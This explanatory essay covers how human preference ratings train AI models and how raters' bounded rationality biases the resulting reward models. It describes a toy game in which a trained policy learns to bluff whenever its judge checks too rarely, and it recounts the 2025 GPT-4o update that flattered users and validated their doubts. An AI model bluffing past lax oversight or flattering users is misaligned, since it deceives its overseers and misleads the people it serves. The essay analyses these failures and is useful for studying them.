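# Bounded rationality in human judges and the limits of rational-player game models of AI training

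## How human judgements train AI models, and what "rational" means in the models of it

Companies train AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's opinions of the models' answers. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices, fit a statistical model to them, and then adjust the language model until the statistical model gives its answers high scores. This technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a plainer name for it is feedback training.

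Any mathematical account of feedback training needs an assumption about how raters choose. The usual assumption is that raters are rational apart from random errors, meaning that they have a settled view of which answer is better and mostly report it. Economists and psychologists have examined such assumptions for some seventy years in the study of bounded rationality, which concerns decision making under limits of time, information and computation. Many theorists who use game theory to predict the result of training also treat the AI as a rational player.

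### From one choice to a trained model

Feedback training starts with a language model that can already write, because its developer has trained it to predict the next word across a huge body of text and then tuned it on sample answers of the desired kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, illustrates the next step with a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, gave only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as president at the time of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

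The training data contain the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. A rater who chose an answer because they knew that Zuma had left office would leave the same record as one who did not know who governs South Africa and chose it because it was longer and more careful.

Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues note, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as politeness or tone have no single correct response to copy. From the comparisons, the developer builds a reward model, a function that gives any answer a number meant to predict what raters prefer. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under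 it. The fitted model can score answers that no person has seen.

The last step trains the language model itself, which theorists call the policy: a rule that turns prompts into answers. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually maximise

expected reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

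where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and τ sets how heavily it counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far from its starting point may score well by exploiting the imperfections. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, but it keeps the same assumption about how raters choose.

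### Where people still do the judging

Human raters are no longer the only source of the training signal. When a program can check an answer, such as a mathematical result or code that has to pass tests, developers can reward the model directly for being right. For other answers, a second AI model can do the rating in a person's place.

The laboratories still use human input. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its transparency page for Claude Sonnet 5.5, another recent model, states that the training mix may include data from users' feedback. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the training material, and Google (2026) kept that entry in a training summary for the same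 model family, updated in July 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.

These documents establish that human preferences are still used in training, but reveal much less about how large a part they play. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on feedback training that outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its raters received, because industrial practice is closed.

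Lambert also gives the simplest explanation of why people are still part of the process, which is that developers rely on preferences when there is no right answer. His example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT, neither of which a program can mark correct. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* gives business customers a similar reason for tuning on pairs of answers, namely that some subjective preferences are hard to capture with labels.

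Safety and contested questions raise the same difficulty with more at stake. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company grants that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but holds that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on context and on values. OpenAI takes this as an argument for written rules, not for more raters. Still, somebody or something has to judge whether a particular reply to a distressed user keeps to the rules, and specialists do not always agree. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. Expert raters agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. (OpenAI presents these ratings as a test of the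 model, which is a different use from training on them.)

### The noisy-rational rater

To get from choices to numbers, the developer needs a formula that links the two. The standard one is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, meaning how good each one is by the rater's own standards, and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably choices follow reward differences. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, and some AI researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. Both names describe "noisy-rational choice", in which people make random errors but choose the better option more often when its advantage is larger.

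If β = 1 and answer A is better by one unit of reward, the rater picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, or 73% of the time. This rises to 88% if A is better by two units and falls to 52% if it is better by a tenth of a unit. A higher β makes the rater choose the better answer more often. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, regardless of the answers. At β = 3 the rater picks an answer that is better by one unit 95% of the time, and as β grows without limit, that probability approaches 100%.

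Reward modelling runs this calculation backwards, from choices to rewards. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the reward difference that best fits this result is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding ten to every reward would not change the predicted choices. The choices alone also can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, because a reward difference of half a unit with β = 2 gives the same 73%. Liu and colleagues therefore write the formula without β, which amounts to setting it to 1 and including its effect in the scale of the rewards.

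### Noise and bias

In the 73% case, a noisy-rational rater gets more than a quarter of individual choices wrong. These errors do little harm if there are enough choices, because they have no consistent direction and largely cancel out. Collecting more choices does not cancel out errors that consistently favour one side, as the following example shows.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief. Answer A corrects it, answer B agrees with it, and A is truly better by one unit. If raters' errors are purely random, A should win 73% of comparisons. With 100 ratings, the observed share would usually fall between 64% and 82%, and with 10,000, between 72% and 74%. The errors average out as ratings accumulate, so the reward model ranks A first by about the right margin.

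Now suppose that agreement is pleasant to read, and that this adds 1.5 units to how good B seems to every rater. The apparent difference becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and A wins only 38% of the time. This is bias, a rating error with a consistent direction. Collecting 10,000 ratings instead of 100 makes the estimate of 38% more precise but does not move it back towards 73%, and the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that confirms the user's mistake.

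Something like this seems to have contributed to a failure at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to the GPT-4o model made it noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote afterwards that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", though in its preliminary account it blamed several changes in combination. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and OpenAI relied on the trial. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and side-by-side preferences, so a larger one would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

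### Rational choice and its limits

"Rational" has a narrower meaning in economics than in ordinary speech. A rational chooser may have any aims, as long as their preferences are consistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the standard conditions. Preferences must be complete, meaning that the person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other two conditions concern gambles. Continuity requires that, for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as the middle option. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two options, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking.

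In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. That is, some function u gives each outcome a number, and the person ranks gambles by

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where each p is the probability of the outcome x beside it. Consider an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. For someone whose utility is simply money, it is worth ½(−10) + ½(20) = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the value falls to zero, and such a person prefers the first gamble.

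The theorem matters for feedback training because it gives the conditions under which a single number can represent a person's preferences, and a reward model outputs a single number. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold for raters, whose preferences drift during labelling, shift with the wording of the task and are sometimes circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious about circular preferences, because much of the experimental evidence for them compares choices that people made at different times, and people who change their minds have not contradicted themselves. That is a fair defence of human rationality, but it helps feedback training less, because one function has to fit choices made at many times and usually by many people.

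Economists can also reply with Milton Friedman's argument that a model may describe people as if they maximised utility, without any claim that they calculate, as long as their behaviour fits. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, thought this left out the part worth studying. He wanted to replace perfect rationality with behaviour compatible with the information and computing power people have. One of his examples was chess, which some people play very well even though finding the best move by exhaustive calculation would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

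His best-known suggestion for how they manage such problems is satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that reaches it. A rater who is paid by the task and works this way might read the first answer, find it good enough and mark it as the winner. This may be sensible, given the effort that careful comparison takes. But whenever both answers are good enough, the rater picks the first, so the errors consistently favour that position. Cognitive limits can therefore cause bias as well as noise, and the noisy-rational formula accounts only for noise.

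### Games and equilibrium

During training, a model's answers change in response to human ratings, which is why some theorists describe the process as a game. A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

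A toy example has two players. The policy can answer carefully or bluff, and the judge (a rater in the role of a player) can check the answer or trust it. Approval adds 2 to the policy's payoff, and careful work subtracts 1. The right verdict adds 4 to the judge's payoff, checking subtracts 1, and approving a bluff adds nothing. Each cell lists the policy's payoff first.

| | Judge checks | Judge trusts |
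|---|---|---|
| Policy answers carefully | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Policy bluffs | 0, 3 | 2, 0 |

No single pair of actions is stable. If the judge always trusts, the policy does better by bluffing; if the policy always bluffs, the judge does better by checking; if the judge always checks, the policy does better by working carefully; and if the policy always works carefully, the judge does better by trusting. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise. The judge checks half the time, which gives a bluff an expected payoff of ½ × 2 = 1, the same as a careful answer. The policy bluffs a quarter of the time, which gives trusting an expected payoff of ¾ × 4 = 3, the same as checking.

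The prediction depends on both players being able to find the predicted strategies and keep to them. Suppose a tired judge checks only 40% of the time, out of habit. A bluff is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, more than a careful answer, so the policy's best response is always to bluff. A rational judge would notice and check more, but a judge who follows a habit may not. The policy does not need to reason about the judge, because training makes highly rewarded answers more common.

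If raters are not noisy-rational, what does a reward model fitted to their choices reward? And if judges and policies learn or follow habits instead of reasoning their way to an equilibrium, what do the game models leave out about the outcome of training?

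## What behavioural research says about raters

The noisy-rational formula assumes that raters make only random mistakes, which become more common as two answers get closer in quality. Psychologists who study limited judgement mostly think that real errors do not fit this pattern neatly. They disagree about why, which matters for feedback training because each explanation predicts different mistakes and suggests a different remedy. The classic experiments concern guesses, gambles and opinion polls. Studies of people who rate AI answers are newer and much smaller, and they support some of the predictions better than others.

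### Errors with a direction

Starting in the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which people broke the rules of probability and consistent choice, and tended to break them in the same direction. They attributed these errors to heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard question with an easier one. Their best-known example describes Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. Participants judge whether she is more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which resembles Linda more, but it can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

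Behavioural research predicts that raters will find a claim more convincing when it includes specific detail, even when that detail makes it less likely to be true. An answer that blames a bridge collapse on corroded bolts in the northern pier could be wrong in more ways than one that only mentions corrosion, but it sounds better informed.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked participants to estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A rater's previous score, or a score suggested by an AI assistant, might shift the rater's next score in the same way.

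Framing experiments change the wording of a choice but not its content. In the standard one, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 72% of participants chose the first programme. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths (400 people will die, or there is a one-third chance that nobody will), and 78% of them chose the gamble. A rater might likewise prefer an answer that says 90% of patients survive an operation to one that says 10% die.

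Anchoring and the framing effect in the disease problem are among the sturdier results in psychology. In the 2014 Many Labs project, research groups retested 13 classic effects with more than 6,000 participants. Anchoring was stronger than in the original study, and the framing effect was roughly half its original size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a meta-analysis of later experiments found that the predictors in prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky's own theory of risky choice) and its rivals could not fully account for the framing effect.

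The Linda result is also reliable when experimenters use the original wording, but researchers dispute what it means. In one study, the share of people who made the error fell from 77% to 27% when experimenters asked which description was more frequent instead of more probable. Many people apparently don't read "probable" in its mathematical sense. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, is less certain to apply to feedback training. Rating work involves small stakes and repeated choices, and some experiments with one or the other have failed to find loss aversion.

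Another disputed case, the taxi problem, bears directly on fact-checking. In a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab in a hit-and-run as Blue. Most people put the probability that it was Blue at 80%. But out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs and 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue, so the usual textbook answer is 12/29, or about 41%. Similarly, if a rater who judges correctly 80% of the time checks a model that is right 85% of the time, most of the answers the rater marks as false will be true.

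People do not always neglect such base rates, however. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues gave participants a similar problem but let them draw the descriptions blindly from an urn, so they could see that the base rate applied. These participants did not neglect it. If the presentation of a task causes the error, a developer should rewrite the task before looking for better raters.

### Simple rules and limited effort

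Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of Tversky and Kahneman, accepts that heuristics are biased but denies that this makes them irrational. His school studies which environments suit a given rule, an approach known as "ecological rationality". Its main example is take-the-best, a rule for questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. A person looks first at the most reliable clue, such as whether each city has a team in the top football league. If only one city does, the person picks that city and stops. If both or neither do, the person moves on to the next clue, and guesses if no clue distinguishes the cities.

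Take-the-best ignores most of the available information, but in comparisons across many data sets, it and similar rules have predicted new cases better than linear regression, which weighs every clue. This was particularly true when there were few cases to learn from. With little data, regression fits random quirks of the sample as well as the real pattern. A simpler rule is more biased, but its predictions vary less from one sample to the next, so its total error can be lower.

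A rater who uses take-the-best might prefer whichever answer cites sources, and read further only if both do or neither does. This is quick and mostly right as long as accurate answers cite sources more often than inaccurate ones. Mistakes should therefore cluster where the less accurate answer is the one that cites sources. A developer can't count on citations remaining a sign of accuracy, because training changes the answers. Critics add that take-the-best requires more work than it seems to, since somebody has to work out beforehand which clues are most reliable, and a rater who is new to medical questions hasn't done that.

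In Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's account, called resource rationality, a good mental strategy makes the best use of limited time and computation, even if the resulting answer is biased. Suppose a rater starts from a suggested score that is 40 points too high and corrects it in steps, each of which halves the remaining error. The first step removes 20 points of error, the second 10, the third 5 and the fourth 2.5. If a step is worth the effort only when it removes at least 4 points, the rater should stop after three steps, with 5 points of error left. If the job pays by the task and a step must remove at least 8 points to be worth the time, the rater should stop after two, with 10 points left. The remaining error is always in the direction of the suggested score, so it is a bias, even though the rater has used their effort sensibly.

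Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 by varying the penalties for delay and for mistakes. Participants' estimates stayed closer to the anchor when the payment scheme penalised delay, and moved further from it when the scheme penalised mistakes. If raters behave like this, pay and deadlines affect how biased they are, and a developer can get somewhat more accurate ratings by paying for accuracy. But Tversky and Kahneman had reported in 1974 that paying for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, so it is unclear how much this would help.

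### Preferences that form during the question

Raters may also have no settled preference to report, which is a harder problem for reward modelling. In the classic study, published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about equal average value, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a one-third chance of winning $16 (with a small loss otherwise). Many people chose the safer bet but then named a higher selling price for the riskier one. The usual explanation is that people focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the amount when they set a price.

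Preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other, is one of the better-replicated findings in the field. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that it came from careless experiments, added real incentives, and found it again. Slovic later described such preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them while answering, from whatever the question draws their attention to. For raters, this predicts that a side-by-side comparison and a pair of separate scores can rank the same two answers in opposite orders, in which case no single reward function fits both.

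In 1964, Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in interviews years apart. He found that on several issues the earlier answer was a poor predictor of the later one. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people with firm opinions. When he corrected for this kind of error, opinions looked quite stable.

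The same dispute has now arisen over feedback training. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have worked hard on how to combine raters' preferences but have rarely checked whether the ratings reflect preferences at all. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are concerned about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where raters meet unfamiliar cases and several standards apply at once.

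A constructed preference can still be informative. If a rater picks A in 75% of contexts because they weigh legitimate considerations differently from one occasion to the next, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that A has a modest advantage, which is what the noisy-rational formula would record. They reject this reading when there is no underlying preference, or when the choice follows something the model should not learn, such as the order of the answers. They also point out that perfectly consistent raters can still be answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and retesting them would not reveal the difference.

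Context can also shape a choice through the decoy effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues described in 1982. Suppose a rater is torn between answer X, which is more accurate, and answer Y, which is clearer. A third answer, Z, is slightly worse than X in both respects but still more accurate than Y. Nobody should pick Z, yet its presence can tip the choice towards X. This can happen if the rater counts how many rivals each answer beats on each quality. X and Y start with one win each, but adding Z gives X three wins (two on accuracy and one on clarity) and Y two. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that a model of choice based on such rankings can produce the full reversal, even if the chooser considers the same qualities throughout.

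The evidence for decoy effects is weaker than the evidence for preference reversals. Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that the decoy effect was strong when numbers described the options but mostly vanished when people saw pictures or tried the products. Rating prose is closer to the second situation. A decoy is also a third option, so the effect could arise only when raters rank several answers at once, as OpenAI's raters did for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests AI judges, rather than people, for this effect by replacing the third answer in a set and checking whether the order of the first two flips.

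### A loose hold on one's reasons

If people build their preferences while answering, they may not remember them well afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this with a technique called choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters secretly gave them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

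Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each person compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of these choices, they saw a new page with the answer they had selected and a box for their reasons. Four times per person, however, the page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants let 182 of these 200 swaps (91%) pass. The 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 participants.

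One participant picked an answer about how the planet Venus, the "morning star", came to be associated with the Devil. The page then displayed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet. In their explanation, the participant praised this second answer for its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% figure is less worrying for training data than it sounds, because the swap came after the choice. In ordinary rating, the recorded label would have been the original one. A participant could have picked the better answer for a good reason and then skimmed the next page. Wu's breakdown of the written reasons fits this explanation. Only 21% drew on the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer case, while 34.5% drew on the answer the participant had actually chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to trace. Two-fifths of the participants showed some awareness of the swap, including nine who never objected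 during the task but described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

The design also has limits. Participants could see only one answer when they gave their reasons, whereas many rating platforms keep both on the screen, and AI models did most of the coding of the explanations. Wu replies that the swaps may still matter, because in earlier studies people who accepted a swapped choice went on to prefer it later. That would affect training only if something in the rating process misled raters about their own earlier choices. The experiment is stronger evidence against using written reasons as a quality check, because participants' reasons for answers they had rejected were as long as their reasons for answers they had chosen and took about as much time.

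In the same study, Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels in 56.1% of comparisons, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original raters about 63% of the time. The noisy-rational model predicts similar agreement rates for close comparisons. Two independent raters who each pick the better answer 75% of the time will agree in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. So we can't tell from disagreement between people whether their errors are random, or whether they had preferences to begin with. A better test is to give the same person the same item twice.

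### When one person rates the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repeats in two datasets. PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, contains people's scores for chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. PluriHarms contains ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. As *PluriHarms* (2026) acknowledges, its raters were all based in the United States and judged prompts instead of answers, so its ratings differ from ordinary feedback data. Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items that one person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

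Both percentages are imperfect measures of how often people contradict themselves. The PRISM pairs had nearly identical prompts but often different answers. When the researchers also required the answers to match, the number of conflicts fell from 136 to 65. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs they include, and it rose to 54.9% with a much wider pool.

In PluriHarms, all the pairs come from seven pairs of prompts, and only three of those seven make the same request in different words. The researchers expected a difference in the other four, for instance because one prompt asks for more graphic detail about cruelty to a cat. The breakdown in their appendix implies that in about 106 of the 240 supposed conflicts, raters sensibly drew the expected distinction, by more than 15 points.

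The three equivalent pairs give a fairer test. Across them, 16.7% of raters' paired scores were more than 30 points apart.

| Request, in two wordings | Paired scores more than 30 points apart | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

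Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on the app and the reactor. For the app, their swings were noise that cancelled out, and the two averages differ by about one point. For the reactor, the average moved by 15 points, so the wording introduced a bias. One rater gave the first wording 100 and the second 0. The two reactor prompts are arguably not quite the same request, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that a single researcher made these judgements of equivalence. Three pairs are too few to show how often wording produces noise and how often it produces bias.

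For a stricter test, the researchers returned to PRISM and kept only the inconsistent cases in which the same person had scored the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted the remaining 44 cases, in which the scores differed by an average of 35 points, by probable cause.

| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
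| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, since the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The labels also depend partly on the researchers' view of what a person could reasonably have a preference about. They attributed all 18 small-talk cases to non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to care about a greeting. Some of these cases could have other explanations. For example, PRISM's participants scored opening replies from several models together, so the same greeting may have looked better or worse depending on the replies shown with it. If people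 really don't care about greetings, their erratic scores do little harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the least consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. "Consistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores

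Raters whose inconsistency ratio was below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency is a bias towards leniency. But the ratio compares scores for different prompts, so a rater who separates harmless privacy questions from serious ones gets a higher ratio than one who calls every privacy prompt gravely harmful. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how finely raters distinguish between prompts.

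The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with the details. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the first count is about 11%, and the two counts combined are close to 18.6%. Whichever figure is right, the choice of raters affected a noticeable share of verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

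### Attention, ability and easy cases

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording of the item. Carelessness alone would not explain this, though the four cases of confusion in PRISM do look like inattention. They also found that raters' demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in their consistency, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent raters.

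*Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result about screening. Participants took a 20-question reasoning test and then judged, in two rounds, whether GPT-4 had answered other reasoning questions correctly. High scorers on the test gave the same judgement in both rounds 92% of the time, compared with 45% for low scorers. They also disagreed with an expert less often (8% of the time, compared with 34%).

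This study had only ten participants, and the paper does not report the size of either group. For a right-or-wrong judgement, 45% is slightly worse than tossing a coin. More importantly, the test and the rating task used the same sort of question, so the result may only mean that people who can solve a problem are better at marking it. That is useful to a developer hiring raters for mathematics, but it gives little guidance about who should judge a reply to a grieving user.

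Defenders of current practice can also point to richer noise models, which give each rater their own reliability and each item its own difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such models but think they would blur the difference between a rating that contains no information and one that depends on the wording. Their own data partly support the defenders, since a model that treated the app question as difficult would handle its scattered scores well enough. But the shift on the reactor question would need an extra term for wording, which a developer could fit only after collecting ratings of both versions.

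Raters seem more consistent when one answer is clearly better than when the two are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where they were especially likely to have real preferences. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 73.9% of the time where they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The noisy-rational formula predicts a difference in this direction, but with a sample this small, the gap could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers still excluded the "slightly better" judgements when they tested their own reward model, because of the instability.

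### Order, length, fatigue and AI advice

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several biases that could affect raters, including a preference for whatever comes first or last and a tendency to agree. These expectations come from general psychology, and direct measurements on rating tasks give them mixed support.

Raters of AI answers seem to be swayed less by position than shoppers were in a well-known experiment of the 1970s. The shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by nearly four to one. Raters who took the first acceptable answer would show a similar imbalance, but in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI answers, two groups of about 30 people chose the left-hand answer 50.8% and 50.9% of the time, excluding ties. Opposite habits in different people don't seem to have cancelled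 out in those averages. Each person made about 49 comparisons, so chance alone would give individuals' left-hand shares a standard deviation of roughly 7 percentage points, and the actual figures were 5 and 6. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) likewise reports that raters were highly consistent when they saw a pair again after a delay, in reversed order, although they were judging how similar the two answers were, not which was better.

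The raters in that study agreed much more about similarity of form than about similarity of meaning. Their agreement was 0.61 for form and 0.33 for meaning, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If this carries over to preferences, ratings will reflect an answer's form more reliably than its substance.

Length is the most familiar surface feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and 57.7% in PRISM. In the noisy-rational formula with β = 1, this is equivalent to an average advantage of about 0.3 units of reward for the longer answer. Some of this preference may not be bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that longer answers often contain more explanation and evidence,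 and that users sometimes ask for detail. The two accounts of heuristics imply different approaches for developers. A developer should remove the influence of length if raters prefer length for its own sake, but if they use it as a clue to thoroughness, removing it discards real information along with the error.

Tired raters might lean on such clues more heavily. Google DeepMind expects them to fall back on "longer is better" when they can't or won't evaluate the content, as resource rationality would also predict. The evidence on tiredness is thin and mixed. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. By the sixth and seventh batches, two of them were clearly giving longer runs of the same label, and agreement among the three had fallen. But in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), where judges picked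 the more human-seeming of two texts, their rate of choosing one kind of text barely changed over a session (45.9% early on, 45.7% in the middle and 46.0% at the end). Haste was a better sign of unreliable judgement than fatigue in that study, as judges who decided in under 10.6 seconds split almost evenly between the texts, as if guessing.

AI advice may be a stronger influence, because raters increasingly work with AI help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a comparison in which three unaided raters all chose the answer the original user had preferred. Three others first read an AI model's comments, which described the wrong answer's introduction as "more complete and nuanced" and the right answer's closing questions as out of place. All three chose the wrong answer. One of them reported complete confidence, while the unaided raters had each reported 50%.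 The researchers picked this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often AI advice misleads raters. The result resembles anchoring, and it is a reason to check that confident raters are more accurate before giving them more weight.

Influences of this kind are most harmful when many raters share them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about distress. Some people who rate AI answers may also review violent or abusive material for the same employer, and the resulting distress could lead them to favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. If a whole workforce were under the same strain for months, its judgements could shift together, whereas random bad days would only add noise. The usual check of whether raters agree with one another would not catch a shared shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose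 a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured any raters. They point out that public datasets rarely record how long a rater had been working or what the rater had viewed beforehand.

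## How comparisons become rewards, and what happens when the rater is biased

Developers fit a reward model to raters' choices, regardless of the reasons behind them. A preference for accuracy counts the same as a preference for length, or for comforting words after a distressing shift. How raters' errors affect the reward model depends on how closely they resemble the random errors that the noisy-rational formula allows for.

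### Five assumptions about the rater

The formula builds in five assumptions, each of which conflicts with something that people do.

| Assumption | Conflicting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Each option has one value on a single scale | People choose one bet but put a higher price on the other |
| Preferences are transitive | People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (though they may have changed their minds in between) |
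| Other options do not affect a comparison | A slightly worse version of X can make people favour X over Y |
| One β fits all raters and items | People contradict themselves much more on some topics than on others |
| Errors have no direction | Anchors and wording shift many people's answers the same way |

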